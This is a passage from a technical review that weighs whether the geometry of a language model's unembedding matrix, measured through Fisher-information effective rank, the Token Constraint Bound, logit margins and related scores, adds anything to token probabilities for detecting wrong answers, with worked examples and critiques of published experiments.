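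Modenbach acknowledges that he studied only one problem domain and two models. The study has larger gaps as evidence about error detection. He contrasts his measure with entropy in principle but didn't use entropy as a baseline. He tested whether the measure matched the model's representation of the board, not whether it predicted correctness or stability. He also selected only unstable branch points, so the data can't show whether the measure distinguishes them from stable positions. The results suggest that the direction of uncertainty may be meaningful, but they don't yet justify using it as a warning.

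### The sensitivity of the output

A more practical idea is to ask how far the hidden state can move before the output changes noticeably. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose a measure of this called the Token Constraint Bound. (The ICLR 2026 conference lists the paper as *How Stable is the Next Token?*.)

The measure uses the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the token probabilities with respect to h. By the chain rule, J = CW, where C = diag(p) − ppᵀ as before. Row i of J is pᵢ(wᵢ − w̄), so a token's probability responds strongly to movements of h if the token is likely and its row lies far from the average row. Adding up the squared lengths of the rows gives

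‖J‖² = Σᵢ pᵢ²‖wᵢ − w̄‖².

A small move δ changes the probability vector by at most ‖J‖‖δ‖. The change therefore stays below a tolerance ε if the move is shorter than ε/‖J‖, a radius called the Token Constraint Bound. In the example with Paris, Lyon and Rome, ‖J‖ is 0.61, so a tolerance of 0.01 gives a radius of 0.016.

The formula closely resembles the trace of F, Σpᵢ‖wᵢ − w̄‖². One appendix of *Beyond Confidence* wrongly equates the two, although others derive the difference correctly. The trace weights each squared distance by pᵢ and the Jacobian by pᵢ². "Rome", with a probability of only 0.09, contributes half of the trace but less than a quarter of ‖J‖². In matrix form, F is WᵀCW, while the corresponding matrix for the Jacobian is WᵀC²W. The weights differ because F approximates KL divergence, for which a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.002 matters far more than a rise from 0.500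 to 0.501, while the Jacobian treats these two changes as equal.

This has a large effect when many tokens are possible. The table uses perpendicular rows of length 1 and a tolerance of 1.

| Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Trace of F | ‖J‖² | Token Constraint Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens at 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Ten tokens at 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 3.3 |
| A hundred tokens at 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 10.1 |
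| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 50.5 |

The bound is high when the model is nearly certain, but it also rises as the model spreads its probability over more tokens, because no single probability can then change by much. A high bound therefore doesn't show by itself that the model is confident.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and showed the same two regimes. On 309 varied prompts, the bound correlated at 0.95 with the effective vocabulary size, 1/Σpᵢ², so flatter distributions looked more stable. On 360 prompts that produced confident predictions, that correlation fell to 0.08, and the bound instead correlated at 0.62 with the gap between the two highest logits. The experiments did not include a comparison between the bound and entropy.

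One experiment tested whether the bound responds to geometry as well as to probabilities. It kept h and the probabilities fixed and moved the rows of the ten most likely competitors halfway towards the row of the top token, or the same distance away from it. For 90% of prompts, the bound rose when the rows moved closer and fell when they moved away. This confirms that two readouts with identical probabilities can differ in sensitivity. But it provides little evidence that the bound is useful, because the row distances are part of the formula, and moving the rows of a real model would also change the logits.

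The strongest evidence that the bound adds information beyond perplexity comes from experiments on choosing prompts. The experimenters either picked prompts that minimised the negative log probability of the target answer or revised prompts to raise both accuracy and the bound. They then varied the prompts slightly, for example by paraphrasing the question or reordering the worked examples, and recorded the lowest accuracy.

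| Prompts | Accuracy | Perplexity | Token Constraint Bound | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.55 | 3.2 | 15.4 | 0.25 |
| Chosen by perplexity | 0.70 | 1.9 | 18.2 | 0.40 |
| Revised for accuracy and the bound | 0.72 | 2.4 | 35.8 | 0.65 |

The last two rows have almost the same ordinary accuracy, but the prompts revised with the bound held up much better, despite their higher perplexity. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score, though, because only one of the two approaches included accuracy as an explicit goal. A fairer test would use the same revisions and accuracy goal, with perplexity or entropy in place of the bound.

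*Beyond Confidence* also reports that perplexity averaged over a whole sequence can hide brief instabilities. The experimenters asked the model to repeat the word "banana" five times and let it continue. The bound dropped sharply at several steps, often when the second most likely token gained probability. Averaging is what hides these instabilities, and the probability of the second most likely token was enough to reveal many of them without any geometry.

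In one arithmetic problem, the model's wrong answers were more stable than its correct one. The model answered correctly with a stability bound of 8.2. Adding the irrelevant remark that the character works seven days a week made the answer wrong and raised the bound to 47. With another set of instructions, the answer was still wrong and the bound reached about 49,000. The bound measured stability as intended, and the study reported correctness only alongside it. A detector that treated low stability as a warning would have ranked the correct answer as more suspect than either wrong one.

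### The distance to a rival token

The Token Constraint Bound limits the combined change in all the probabilities, so it doesn't show when the top token will change. Two nearly tied tokens can swap ranks with hardly any change in the output probabilities. The margin directly indicates when the top token will change, and it can be derived from the logits in a few steps.

Let a be the most likely token and b a rival. The gap between their logits is (w_a − w_b)·h. A move δ changes the gap by (w_a − w_b)·δ, and the most efficient way to reduce it is to move straight along w_b − w_a. Each unit of movement in that direction closes the gap by ‖w_a − w_b‖. The distance to the point where the two tokens tie is therefore

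distance = (z_a − z_b) / ‖w_a − w_b‖.

If two tokens' logits differ by 2, the hidden state's distance to the decision boundary between them is 2 when their unembedding rows are 1 apart and 0.5 when the rows are 4 apart. If these are the only two tokens, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 in both cases, and the entropy is 0.37 nats. The distance differs by a factor of four, but any score that uses only the probabilities is the same.

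In the example with three cities, the logit gap between "Paris" and "Lyon" is 1 and their rows are 2.24 apart, so the distance is 0.45. For "Paris" and "Rome", the gap is 2 and the rows are 3.16 apart, so the distance is 0.63. The margin is the smaller distance, 0.45. The nearest rival is not always the second most likely token. A token with a logit gap of 1 and a row 1 away from the top token's row is at a distance of 1, while a less likely token with a gap of 2 and a row 4 away is at a distance of 0.5.

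The formula is exact for the nearest rival token. For any other rival, it gives a lower bound on the distance to the region where that rival ranks first, because a third token may still have a higher logit when the rival ties with the top token. The final normalisation also keeps h at a roughly fixed length, so the shortest straight path usually leaves the set of states the model can produce. The formula therefore gives a distance through the surrounding space rather than along that set.

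Mabrok describes the same picture as dividing the space into regions, one for each token. If all the rows have equal length and the readout has no bias terms, a state belongs to the token whose row is nearest. He calls the share of the space where no token wins confidently the "expressibility gap", and predicts that it grows in proportion to the threshold for confidence. In the six models he tested, the measured slopes were between 0.87 and 1.12. This result is a useful check on the geometry, but any smooth spread of states across the boundaries would make the relation proportional for small thresholds. The result also doesn't show that states near a boundary lead to wrong answers.

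### Margin scores and wrong answers

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on that question in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*. They adapted two scores used in image classification to detect images that belong to none of the classifier's classes. For both, a low score means high uncertainty.

The score fDBD (for "fast decision-boundary-based detector") computes the distance above for each of the k most likely rivals, divides by the length of the hidden state, and takes the average. In the example, h has length 1.41, so with both rivals included fDBD is 0.38. NCI, whose name comes from a phenomenon called neural collapse, measures how closely the hidden state lines up with the row of the top token:

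NCI = w_a·(h − μ) / ‖h − μ‖.

The reference point μ should be the average hidden state in training, which is impractical to compute for a language model. The paper instead uses the point where all the logits are as equal as possible. If the readout has no bias terms, that point is the origin, and NCI becomes the top logit divided by the length of h, or 2.12 in the example. fDBD uses the same reference point, so its divisor is the length of h. On one test, NCI had an AUROC of 0.661 with the origin as the reference point. With the average of hidden states from a sample of training questions, its AUROC was 0.628, slightly below that of perplexity.

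NCI uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The training loss doesn't depend on that level either, so it isn't obvious why it would help find errors. The distances in fDBD depend only on differences between logits and between unembedding rows, so they have a more direct interpretation.

The experimenters asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to reason step by step through three sets of questions: CSQA (multiple-choice common sense), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra). They averaged each score over all the tokens of the response and tested whether it separated right final answers from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC of the two scores, perplexity and the best of nine other methods.

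| Model and questions | Perplexity | Best other method | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CSQA | 0.632 | 0.660 (maximum probability) | 0.661 | 0.692 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.696 | 0.743 (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.763 | 0.764 |
| Llama, AQuA | 0.729 | 0.715 (lexical similarity) | 0.744 | 0.762 |
| Qwen, CSQA | 0.619 | 0.680 (asking the model) | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.715 | 0.762 (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.758 | 0.772 |
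| Qwen, AQuA | 0.717 | 0.742 (average log probability) | 0.782 | 0.782 |

SelfCheckGPT and lexical similarity compare several sampled responses, while the others need only one. fDBD, with k chosen on separate questions, came first in all six cases, beating the strongest alternative by 0.01 to 0.05. It added less than a millisecond to the Llama model's 32 milliseconds per token. Semantic entropy did poorly here, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.70, but the experimenters used only three samples per question for it, and different lines of reasoning are hard to group by meaning.

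The pattern held on other models. On the larger Qwen-3-32B, fDBD beat perplexity on all three sets by 0.04 to 0.11, although NCI fell slightly behind perplexity on GSM8K. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fDBD reached 0.678 and NCI 0.682 with the Llama model, compared with 0.638 for perplexity. The gains are consistent enough that chance is unlikely to explain all of them. Individual gains are less certain, since AQuA has only 254 questions, which gives an AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.03.

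These results don't establish that the geometry is responsible. Next-token entropy was not among the baselines. Perplexity uses only the probability of the chosen token, while fDBD can use a thousand or more alternatives, so fDBD could have an advantage because it uses more of the distribution. On CSQA, the number of alternatives barely mattered, with an AUROC of 0.686 for one and 0.692 for a thousand. This suggests that most of the signal lies in the gap between the two leading tokens. The decisive control would average the same logit gaps without dividing by the distances between unembedding rows. If that score did as well as fDBD, the row geometry would add nothing, but the paper doesn't report it.

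The comparison with maximum probability is also less informative than it looks. Maximum probability had an AUROC between 0.499 and 0.508 on Qwen-2.5-7B, and exactly 0.500 on three of the four smaller Qwen-3 models. A score that is the same for every answer has an AUROC of 0.500, which suggests that this version of the baseline was saturated. Eusebi and colleagues, by contrast, report good results for maximum probability on multiple-choice questions.

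Liu, Pourreza and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where both right and wrong answers are often only a few tokens long. The score is averaged over token positions, and a short factual answer has far fewer of them than a long chain of reasoning. The margin scores have therefore worked better on long outputs than on the short factual questions with which this discussion began.

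## The objection that effective rank restates the token probabilities

Experiments on margins and sensitivity have not yet shown that the unembedding rows themselves help to find wrong answers. Effective rank also faces a theoretical objection. F depends only on the full list of token probabilities, p, and the unembedding matrix, W, which is fixed after training. The effective rank can therefore be computed from p and W without the hidden state, so it can't contain any information about the prompt that p lacks.

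The same is not true of entropy, which reduces the list to a single number. In the earlier case with one token at 0.9 and ten at 0.01, the effective rank of F was 5.7, but the entropy was equivalent to only 1.7 equally likely tokens. Effective rank can therefore add information to entropy, but not to the full distribution.

### How much the argument proves

Taken strictly, the argument proves too much, because the probabilities usually determine the final hidden state as well. In the example with Paris, Lyon and Rome, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "Paris" and "Lyon" is 1, and for "Paris" and "Rome" it is 2. Each log ratio is the dot product of h with the difference between two rows, which gives two equations:

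h₁ − 2h₂ = 1 and h₁ + 3h₂ = 2.

The only solution is h = (1.4, 0.2), the original hidden state. A real vocabulary gives far more equations than unknowns. So a classifier trained on the final hidden state, like entropy, uses only information contained in the probabilities, but that is no reason to stop using either one.

A good summary of p can still be valuable, because a distribution over a quarter of a million tokens is too large for a detector to learn from when only a few thousand answers have been marked right or wrong. Effective rank is worth computing if it is a better summary than those that take less computation, or a useful addition to them.

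Calibration limits how much any summary of the token probabilities can add. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) applies calibration to whole predictions. If a fully calibrated model gives a token 70%, that token comes next in 70% of the contexts where the model predicts the same distribution p. The maximum probability is then the exact chance that the top token comes next, and no other function of p can improve on it.

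Real models came close to this standard in tests. Recalibration, which adjusts a model's predictions to match observed frequencies, reduced the loss on new text by less than 0.34% in each of 45 public checkpoints. That leaves little for effective rank to correct in predictions of ordinary text.

Detecting wrong answers is a different task from predicting what people write. A model could be perfectly calibrated about what people write after "The capital of Australia is" and still favour "Sydney", if that is what they usually write. A model could also have a small average loss but be poorly calibrated on a small group of difficult questions.

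Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also give an extreme example of calibration without knowledge, a model that ignores its prompt and always predicts each token's overall frequency. This model is fully calibrated, but its p never changes, so its effective rank stays the same however little it knows about the question.

### Predicting the count of directions without eigenvalues

Picozzi provides the best evidence for a practical version of the objection. His "effective dimension" is the damped count, Σ λ/(λ + α), rather than the effective rank. To predict it without computing any eigenvalues, he gives each token a a weight,

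qₐ = pₐ‖uₐ − ū‖²,

where uₐ is the token's row of W after a standardisation and ū is the probability-weighted average of those rows. The weight is the token's contribution to the trace of F. He sorts the weights from largest to smallest and uses them in place of the eigenvalues:

predicted count = Σₖ q₍ₖ₎ / (q₍ₖ₎ + α), for k = 1 to r,

where q₍ₖ₎ is the kth largest weight and r is the rank of the readout matrix.

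This substitution would be exact if the rows, measured from their average, were all perpendicular. They never quite are, because they have to balance around that average. When two tokens have probability 0.5 each, their rows lie on opposite sides of the average, along a single direction. The substitution counts two directions, one for each weight, but F has only one. Picozzi uses this case to show that the weights alone can't guarantee a minimum size for the later eigenvalues.

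The three-city example has the same problem. With the original rows, the two largest weights are 0.97 and 0.88, but the eigenvalues are 1.75 and 0.21 because "Lyon" and "Rome" lie on nearly opposite sides of the average. For α = 0.5, the predicted count is 1.30 and the true count is 1.07.

The approximation works better when many tokens are plausible. Picozzi proves upper and lower bounds on the leading eigenvalues in terms of the weights, but the bounds are loose for real models, whose likely tokens form clusters with similar rows. The measured eigenvalues were much closer to the weights than the bounds guarantee. Between the 8th and 64th eigenvalues, the median ratio of eigenvalue to weight was 0.87, and the typical extremes were 0.69 and 1.13.

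For the main test, Picozzi finalized the method on Pythia and GPT-2 models, then applied it to nine models from five other families. He fixed the predictions for 64 new contexts per model before computing the exact eigenvalues. On a smaller set of contexts, he compared the method with two controls, a "flat" spectrum that spread the same trace evenly over all directions and a version that shuffled the weights.

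| Family (models) | Typical eigenvalue error | Error in the count, as a share of its maximum | Flat control, eigenvalues | Shuffled control, eigenvalues | Flat control, count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2) | 1.15-fold | 2.7% | 6.2× | 19.4× | 7.8× |
| GPT-Neo (2) | 1.19-fold | 3.1% | 4.9× | 13.5× | 7.9× |
| Mamba (2) | 1.22-fold | 4.6% | 5.4× | 15.0× | 6.4× |
| Qwen2 (2) | 1.23-fold | 3.6% | 6.3× | 17.1× | 7.9× |
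| RWKV (1) | 1.21-fold | 5.2% | 9.2× | 25.6× | 6.5× |

The last three columns show how many times larger the error was with each control. The eigenvalue errors cover the 8th to the 32nd eigenvalue, and the count errors cover ten values of α.

These predictions are accurate for a formula with no fitted parameters, and they hold for models that are not transformers, such as Mamba and RWKV. But the controls are easy to beat. Eigenvalues are in descending order by definition, so a flat or randomly ordered list could not fit them well. The range tested also leaves out the seven largest eigenvalues, which matter most when only a few tokens are plausible, as is often the case in short factual answers. The approximation is also weakest when few tokens are plausible.

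### What the rows contribute

A second experiment by Picozzi is more relevant to the objection because it removes the rows from the prediction. It replaces every token's squared distance from the average row with the same constant, r/V, which is the average squared length of a standardised row (V is the vocabulary size). Each token's weight becomes (r/V)pₐ, which depends on the token only through its probability.

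The comparison covered 14 models from seven families, with 192 contexts per model from Wikipedia, news articles and narrative passages. All the models shared a vocabulary of 27,450 outcomes. In every family, the probabilities alone predicted the damped count better than the weights that included the rows. If the published log ratios are natural logarithms, including the rows made the error about 1.7 times as large on average.

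If this result holds generally, the damped count is close to

Σₐ pₐ / (pₐ + αV/r),

which is roughly the number of tokens whose probability is well above a threshold. It would stay the same if "Lyon" and "Rome" swapped probabilities, just as entropy does. It also couldn't distinguish a split between two spellings of one answer from a split between two different answers, which was the main reason to expect the geometry to help. The damped count would then be one more measure of how widely the probability is spread, with its own way of treating unlikely tokens.

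Picozzi takes a more moderate view, that the probabilities and the readout structure explain complementary parts of the spectrum. The probabilities account for the number of directions above a threshold, while the rows help predict how quickly the eigenvalues shrink from one to the next. Including the rows improved predictions of this rate of decay in all seven families, lowering the error by about 30% on average.

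Effective rank depends on every eigenvalue's share of the total, so it changes with how fast the eigenvalues decay. Picozzi finds that the kth eigenvalue is roughly proportional to 1/k over the first 80 or so. If 80 eigenvalues were exactly proportional to 1/k, the effective rank would be 34. If they shrank slightly faster, in proportion to 1/k^1.08, the effective rank would be 29. We therefore can't infer how much the rows contribute to effective rank from a result about the damped count.

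Another of Picozzi's experiments bears on whether similar rows identify interchangeable tokens. He grouped the vocabulary into clusters and expected smaller responses within clusters than between them in new contexts. Instead, the median response within clusters was 1.2 to 3.1 times as large as the response between them. This counts against using one fixed grouping for every prompt, though it doesn't rule out groupings that depend on the context.

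In his main experiments, Picozzi uses the geometry to compare models, steer them and edit facts. He doesn't relate the effective dimension to whether an answer is right in those experiments, or propose it as an uncertainty score. His results are evidence about what the count contains, but they don't show whether that content would help to detect errors.

### Dependence on coordinates

The coordinates used to describe a hidden state can change without affecting the model's predictions. If every final hidden state h is replaced with Ah, for some invertible matrix A, and W is replaced with WA⁻¹, the logits stay the same because WA⁻¹Ah = Wh. Every probability therefore stays the same too. But F becomes A⁻ᵀFA⁻¹, which generally has different eigenvalues.

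Suppose F has two eigenvalues of 1 for one prompt, which gives an effective rank of 2. If A stretches the second coordinate by a factor of ten, the eigenvalues become 1 and 0.01, and the effective rank falls to 1.06. The table also includes a second prompt for the same model.

| Prompt | Sensitivity along the two coordinates | Effective rank | Sensitivity after the change | Effective rank after the change |
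|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 and 0.01 | 1.06 |
| Second | 0.01 and 1 | 1.06 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 2 |

The first prompt has a higher effective rank than the second before the change and a lower one after it. The AUROC of effective rank could therefore change even though the model's answers stay the same. This can happen in practice because RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, and a programmer may build those weights into W instead. The two versions of the model give identical outputs but can have different effective ranks.

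The ordinary rank of F does not change with the coordinates, but it is normally the same for every prompt, so it can't replace effective rank. Margin and sensitivity scores share effective rank's weakness of depending on the coordinates, because they use distances between rows.

One defence is that a trained model's coordinates are not entirely arbitrary. For instance, rounding errors occur in the coordinates the computer uses, so those are the right coordinates for measuring how much rounding would disturb the output. It's less clear why they should be the right ones for judging whether the model knows an answer.

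Picozzi's standardisation removes the dependence in two steps. He first subtracts the average row from each row, because an equal change in every logit doesn't change the token probabilities. He then replaces the columns of the matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1 that span the same space. Multiplying W by A⁻¹ mixes its columns but doesn't change the space they span. The two versions of the model therefore have the same standardised rows, apart from a rotation or reflection, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

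However, in the example with three cities, standardising the rows removes all the information about which cities have similar rows, because there are only three tokens and two coordinates. The effective rank rises from 1.40 to 1.74, and swapping the probabilities of "Lyon" and "Rome" no longer changes it, although the same swap lowered it with the original rows.

A real model has far fewer coordinates than tokens, so some of that information survives. But standardisation equalises directions that the original W stretched by different amounts, and the case for effective rank depends partly on those differences. Picozzi's comparison with and without the rows also used standardised rows, and the rows might contribute more in the model's own coordinates.

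The number of tokens in the calculation also matters. For some of his spectra, Picozzi kept only the 512 most likely tokens, which held 90% of the probability on average, and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. He had aimed for 99%, but no context reached that with 512 tokens, and only 6% did with 1,024. The truncation did little harm over the first 80 eigenvalues, where a calculation with the full vocabulary gave the same rate of decay.

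Effective rank is more sensitive to the number of tokens kept. In the earlier example with 10% of the probability spread over a thousand tokens, keeping only 512 tokens would lower it from about 75 to about 49. Two studies of the same model could differ by this much just because they kept different numbers of tokens.

### How training shapes the unembedding matrix

The effective rank of F can differ between models because of how each W was trained, even if the models are equally unsure. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) provide the most extensive evidence on this in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained 108 small models with 4 to 75 million parameters (not counting embeddings) and measured the effective rank of W from its singular values.

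Batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update) had a large effect. Larger batches consistently gave a higher effective rank, but the loss was lowest at intermediate batch sizes. Stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, also raised the effective rank, but its effect on the loss depended on model size. The learning rate strongly affected the loss but had little effect on the rank.

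The best models tended to have a high effective rank, but there were many exceptions. Among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80% of its maximum. It did not reliably predict the loss on other kinds of text, fine-tuning results, or how much the models forgot after fine-tuning. Models with a low effective rank tended to be damaged more by quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, but this relationship was much clearer in the smallest models than in the largest.

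Kulkarni and colleagues also tested an earlier claim that low rank makes small models deteriorate late in training. The effective rank of Pythia-14M fell sharply as its loss rose. A model of the same size with a nearly identical design showed neither effect. Another version, trained on less text with smaller batches, had a much lower effective rank but didn't deteriorate, so low rank alone doesn't explain the deterioration.

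These findings concern W as a whole, so the effective rank of F may still rank one model's answers. But they make comparing its values between models unreliable. If F has an effective rank of 40 in one model and 60 in another, the difference may come from batch size or weight decay. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing such measures only between models trained under matched settings.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to Read Out* that the readout also develops at its own pace during training. They took a hidden state from an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B for the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". With that checkpoint's own unembedding matrix, "is" had a higher probability than the correct "are". With the matrix from the end of training, the same hidden state gave "are" the higher probability. Changing only the matrix changed p, and with it F.

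To test whether the readout's learning rate controls this timing, they trained 31-million-parameter models with that rate set to 0.25, 1 and 4 times its normal value. They described the rows of W as combinations of learned directions and recorded the training step at which each direction was strongest. The median step fell from 128 to 64 to 32 as the rate increased. The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats.

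The experiment had only one run at each rate and did not measure effective rank. It still suggests that a readout measure can reflect how far the readout has developed as well as what the hidden state contains. This concern applies mainly to early checkpoints, because the gap between the hidden states and the readout had largely closed by step 2,048 in these runs.

### A test that could settle the objection

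If the practical objection is right, effective rank will not improve a detector that already uses good summaries of the probabilities. To test this, experimenters would train a classifier to predict whether answers are right from their entropy, maximum probability and, say, the 100 highest token probabilities in order. They would then add the effective rank of F, retrain the classifier and measure the gain in AUROC on new questions. The classifier should be able to learn nonlinear relationships, because effective rank is a complicated function of the probabilities and could otherwise seem useful only because the first classifier was too simple.

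A gain alone would not show that the geometry matters, because effective rank also summarises thousands of unlikely tokens outside the top 100. To separate the two explanations, experimenters could run a control that keeps the real probabilities but shuffles the rows among tokens, then recompute F and its effective rank. They should use the same shuffle for every question, repeat the test with several shuffles, and exchange rows only between tokens of similar frequency, whose rows are more likely to have similar lengths.

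If the real and shuffled rows gave the same gain, effective rank would be a useful summary of the probabilities but the directions of the rows would add nothing. A larger gain with the real rows would be evidence against the objection, and no gain with either would support it. The test should use both the original and the standardised rows, since a gain that appeared only with the original rows would depend on the model's coordinates.

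The gain may be as small as the gains Liang and colleagues found from adding hidden-state features to their classifiers, so the test needs many questions. Reducing the standard error of an AUROC to 0.01 would take about 2,300 questions. Comparing both classifiers on the same answers would reduce that number, because their errors would largely overlap.

A fair test also needs short answers in the model's own words, so that the competing tokens are words such as "Sydney" and "Canberra". In a multiple-choice test where the model answers with a letter, the competing tokens are "A", "B", "C" and "D". The distances between their rows reflect how the model uses those letters and have little to do with the answers they stand for.

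## The view that uncertainty sits in directions the readout barely reads

Some researchers argue that hidden states differ clearly between questions a model can answer and questions it can't, but mainly along low-sensitivity directions, so the difference barely changes the output. If they are right, even a perfect summary of the token probabilities would be a poor error detector, and a classifier trained on the hidden state could catch errors that entropy and effective rank miss.

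### Faint or absent

In the final hidden state, such a signal is usually faint in the output rather than invisible. As in the example with three cities, the probabilities determine h exactly if W still has full column rank after we subtract its average row from every row.

Suppose two tokens have probability 0.5 each, and their rows differ by only 0.001 along some direction. Moving h by 10 in that direction changes the log ratio of the two probabilities by 0.01, so they become 0.5025 and 0.4975. The entropy falls by about 0.00001 nats, which is too small for any practical detector to measure. But anyone with the exact probabilities could divide the 0.01 change in the log ratio by 0.001 and recover the movement of 10.

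Researchers usually look for these directions using the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches a step along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If W stretches a direction by a factor of σ, the sensitivity along it (δᵀFδ for a step δ of length 1) is at most σ² for every prompt. But a direction with a large singular value still has low sensitivity if it raises all the logits equally or affects only very unlikely tokens, and every direction has low sensitivity when the model is nearly certain. Small singular values therefore identify only directions that have low sensitivity for all prompts.

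Some information is absent from the final state. The last normalisation removes the vector's length, which cannot be recovered from h or the probabilities. Later layers can also erase information held in earlier ones. A classifier trained on a middle layer may therefore use information that never reaches the readout, so its success is weak evidence about the geometry of W.

### Neurons that change entropy but not the answer

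The clearest evidence that models use weak directions comes from research on how they regulate confidence. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found neurons in the last layer with large output weights but very little direct effect on the logits. This was puzzling because weight decay shrinks weights that don't help the model. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains what these "entropy neurons" do.

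A neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, the running sum that the final normalisation turns into h. We can illustrate the effect by adding a third coordinate to the three-city example, with a zero entry in every row of W (a real model would have tiny entries instead). In this example, the vector before normalisation is (7, 1, 5), and an entropy neuron adds 10.8 to the third coordinate.

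| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Vector before normalisation | (7, 1, 5) | (7, 1, 15.8) |
| Root mean square | 5 | 10 |
| Hidden state h | (1.4, 0.2, 1) | (0.7, 0.1, 1.58) |
| Logits (Paris, Lyon, Rome) | 3, 2, 1 | 1.5, 1, 0.5 |
| Probabilities | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.83 | 1.02 |

The neuron doesn't change the first two coordinates but doubles the root mean square, so normalisation halves both coordinates. Every logit also halves, which brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean and adds a learned constant after the division. That constant doesn't shrink with the rest, so two nearly tied tokens can still swap ranks in GPT-2.

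Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism on GPT-2 Small. They fixed one neuron's activation at its average value and measured how much the loss changed over 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the measurement with the normalisation's divisor held at its original value. In the worked example, this would cancel the neuron's effect completely. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with the divisor fixed, in some cases a small fraction of its original size.

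The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small has 768 singular values, which drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into the dozen or so directions after that drop. Llama 2 7B has a similar group of neurons, and the results for Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B were broadly consistent. When a text repeats an earlier passage, these neurons raise the entropy of the prediction, which limits the loss if the repetition stops.

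These experiments show that weak directions matter, but not that they carry information missing from the output. The neurons work by changing output entropy, so entropy already reflects their activity. The same is probably true of the pair of features that *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* later found in weak directions, since their activity tracks output entropy. A detector that uses these directions may partly be measuring entropy indirectly.

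### Uncertainty in a direction the readout does read

Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which are a sensible guess when the context gives little help. To change the logits this way, the neurons must write to directions that W reads clearly.

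In one training run of a GPT-2-sized model with 768 coordinates and no bias in its readout, coordinate 275 came to play a similar role. After 600 training steps, a hidden state that was zero in every other coordinate gave each token a probability roughly equal to its overall frequency. A neuron could push the coordinate further below zero in an ambiguous context, or back towards zero when the context made a specific token likely.

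The coordinate got this role by chance. In the random initial embeddings, the token for "the" had a value of −3.7 there. Because "the" made up about 3.4% of the text, it pulled the coordinate's average down to −0.22. The first training step lowered the coordinate in the unembedding rows of tokens that often follow "the", which tend to be common tokens. On the second step, neurons began pushing states towards common tokens, which made the coordinate more negative for 98% of inputs. The next round of updates reinforced the pattern.

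Two other coordinates also contributed. Coordinate 360 favoured tokens that start a document, and coordinate 573 favoured tokens in the middle of a word. The best fixed combination predicted the token frequencies with a loss of 7.73, compared with a minimum possible 7.66 and 10.8 for a uniform guess. This single short run shows that a model can represent uncertainty in a direction with a large and direct effect on its output, but it doesn't show whether that direction predicts errors.

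### Impossible questions and intrinsic dimension

Ruscio and Thompson (2026) make a much stronger claim about weak directions in *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*. They argue that models reliably detect uncertain inputs, and that false answers arise because this detection doesn't reach the output.

They tested eight Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on three sets of questions:

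- 500 factual questions, such as "Who wrote Dracula?", on which the models exceeded 85% accuracy.
- 2,000 impossible questions, which had a false premise ("What was George Washington's TikTok username?") or lacked context ("Who won the Super Bowl that year?").
- A "hallucination" set of common misconceptions and obscure facts, on which accuracy was 20–30%.

One of their measures is local intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many directions the hidden states near a given state spread into. It uses the distances r₁ to r_k from that state to its k nearest neighbours:

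dimension = −1 / (average of ln(rᵢ / r_k)).

In a space with many dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies near its edge, so the neighbours are almost equally far away and the logarithms are close to zero. An average of −0.1, for example, gives a dimension of 10.

| Model | Factual | Hallucination set | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.8 | 15.1 | 18.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 9.7 | 12.6 | 14.3 |
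| Qwen-3-32B | 10.4 | 14.7 | 16.8 |

The difference is consistent in direction but smaller in language models than Ruscio and Thompson claim. They describe a two- to threefold increase, but their own figures for language models are 1.2 to 1.6 times the factual value. Only the image generator, PixArt-Σ, reaches the claimed range, with 12.5 for paradoxical prompts and 5.0 for ordinary ones.

The question sets also differ in how much their wording varies. Many factual questions follow one template, such as those about the capitals of Greece, Poland and Sweden, and similar wording tends to produce similar hidden states. The impossible questions deliberately vary in style. Some or all of the extra dimensions could therefore come from this variety. A fairer comparison would use the same templates for facts the model knows and facts it doesn't.

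### Is the boundary direction really weak?

Ruscio and Thompson tested whether this difference affects the output by calculating the average hidden state for factual questions and for uncertain ones at each layer. The "boundary direction" points from the factual average to the uncertain one. They moved states by 0.001 along it, measured the change in KL divergence, and divided by the square of the step to estimate the sensitivity along that direction. They did the same for random directions and also tried much larger steps.

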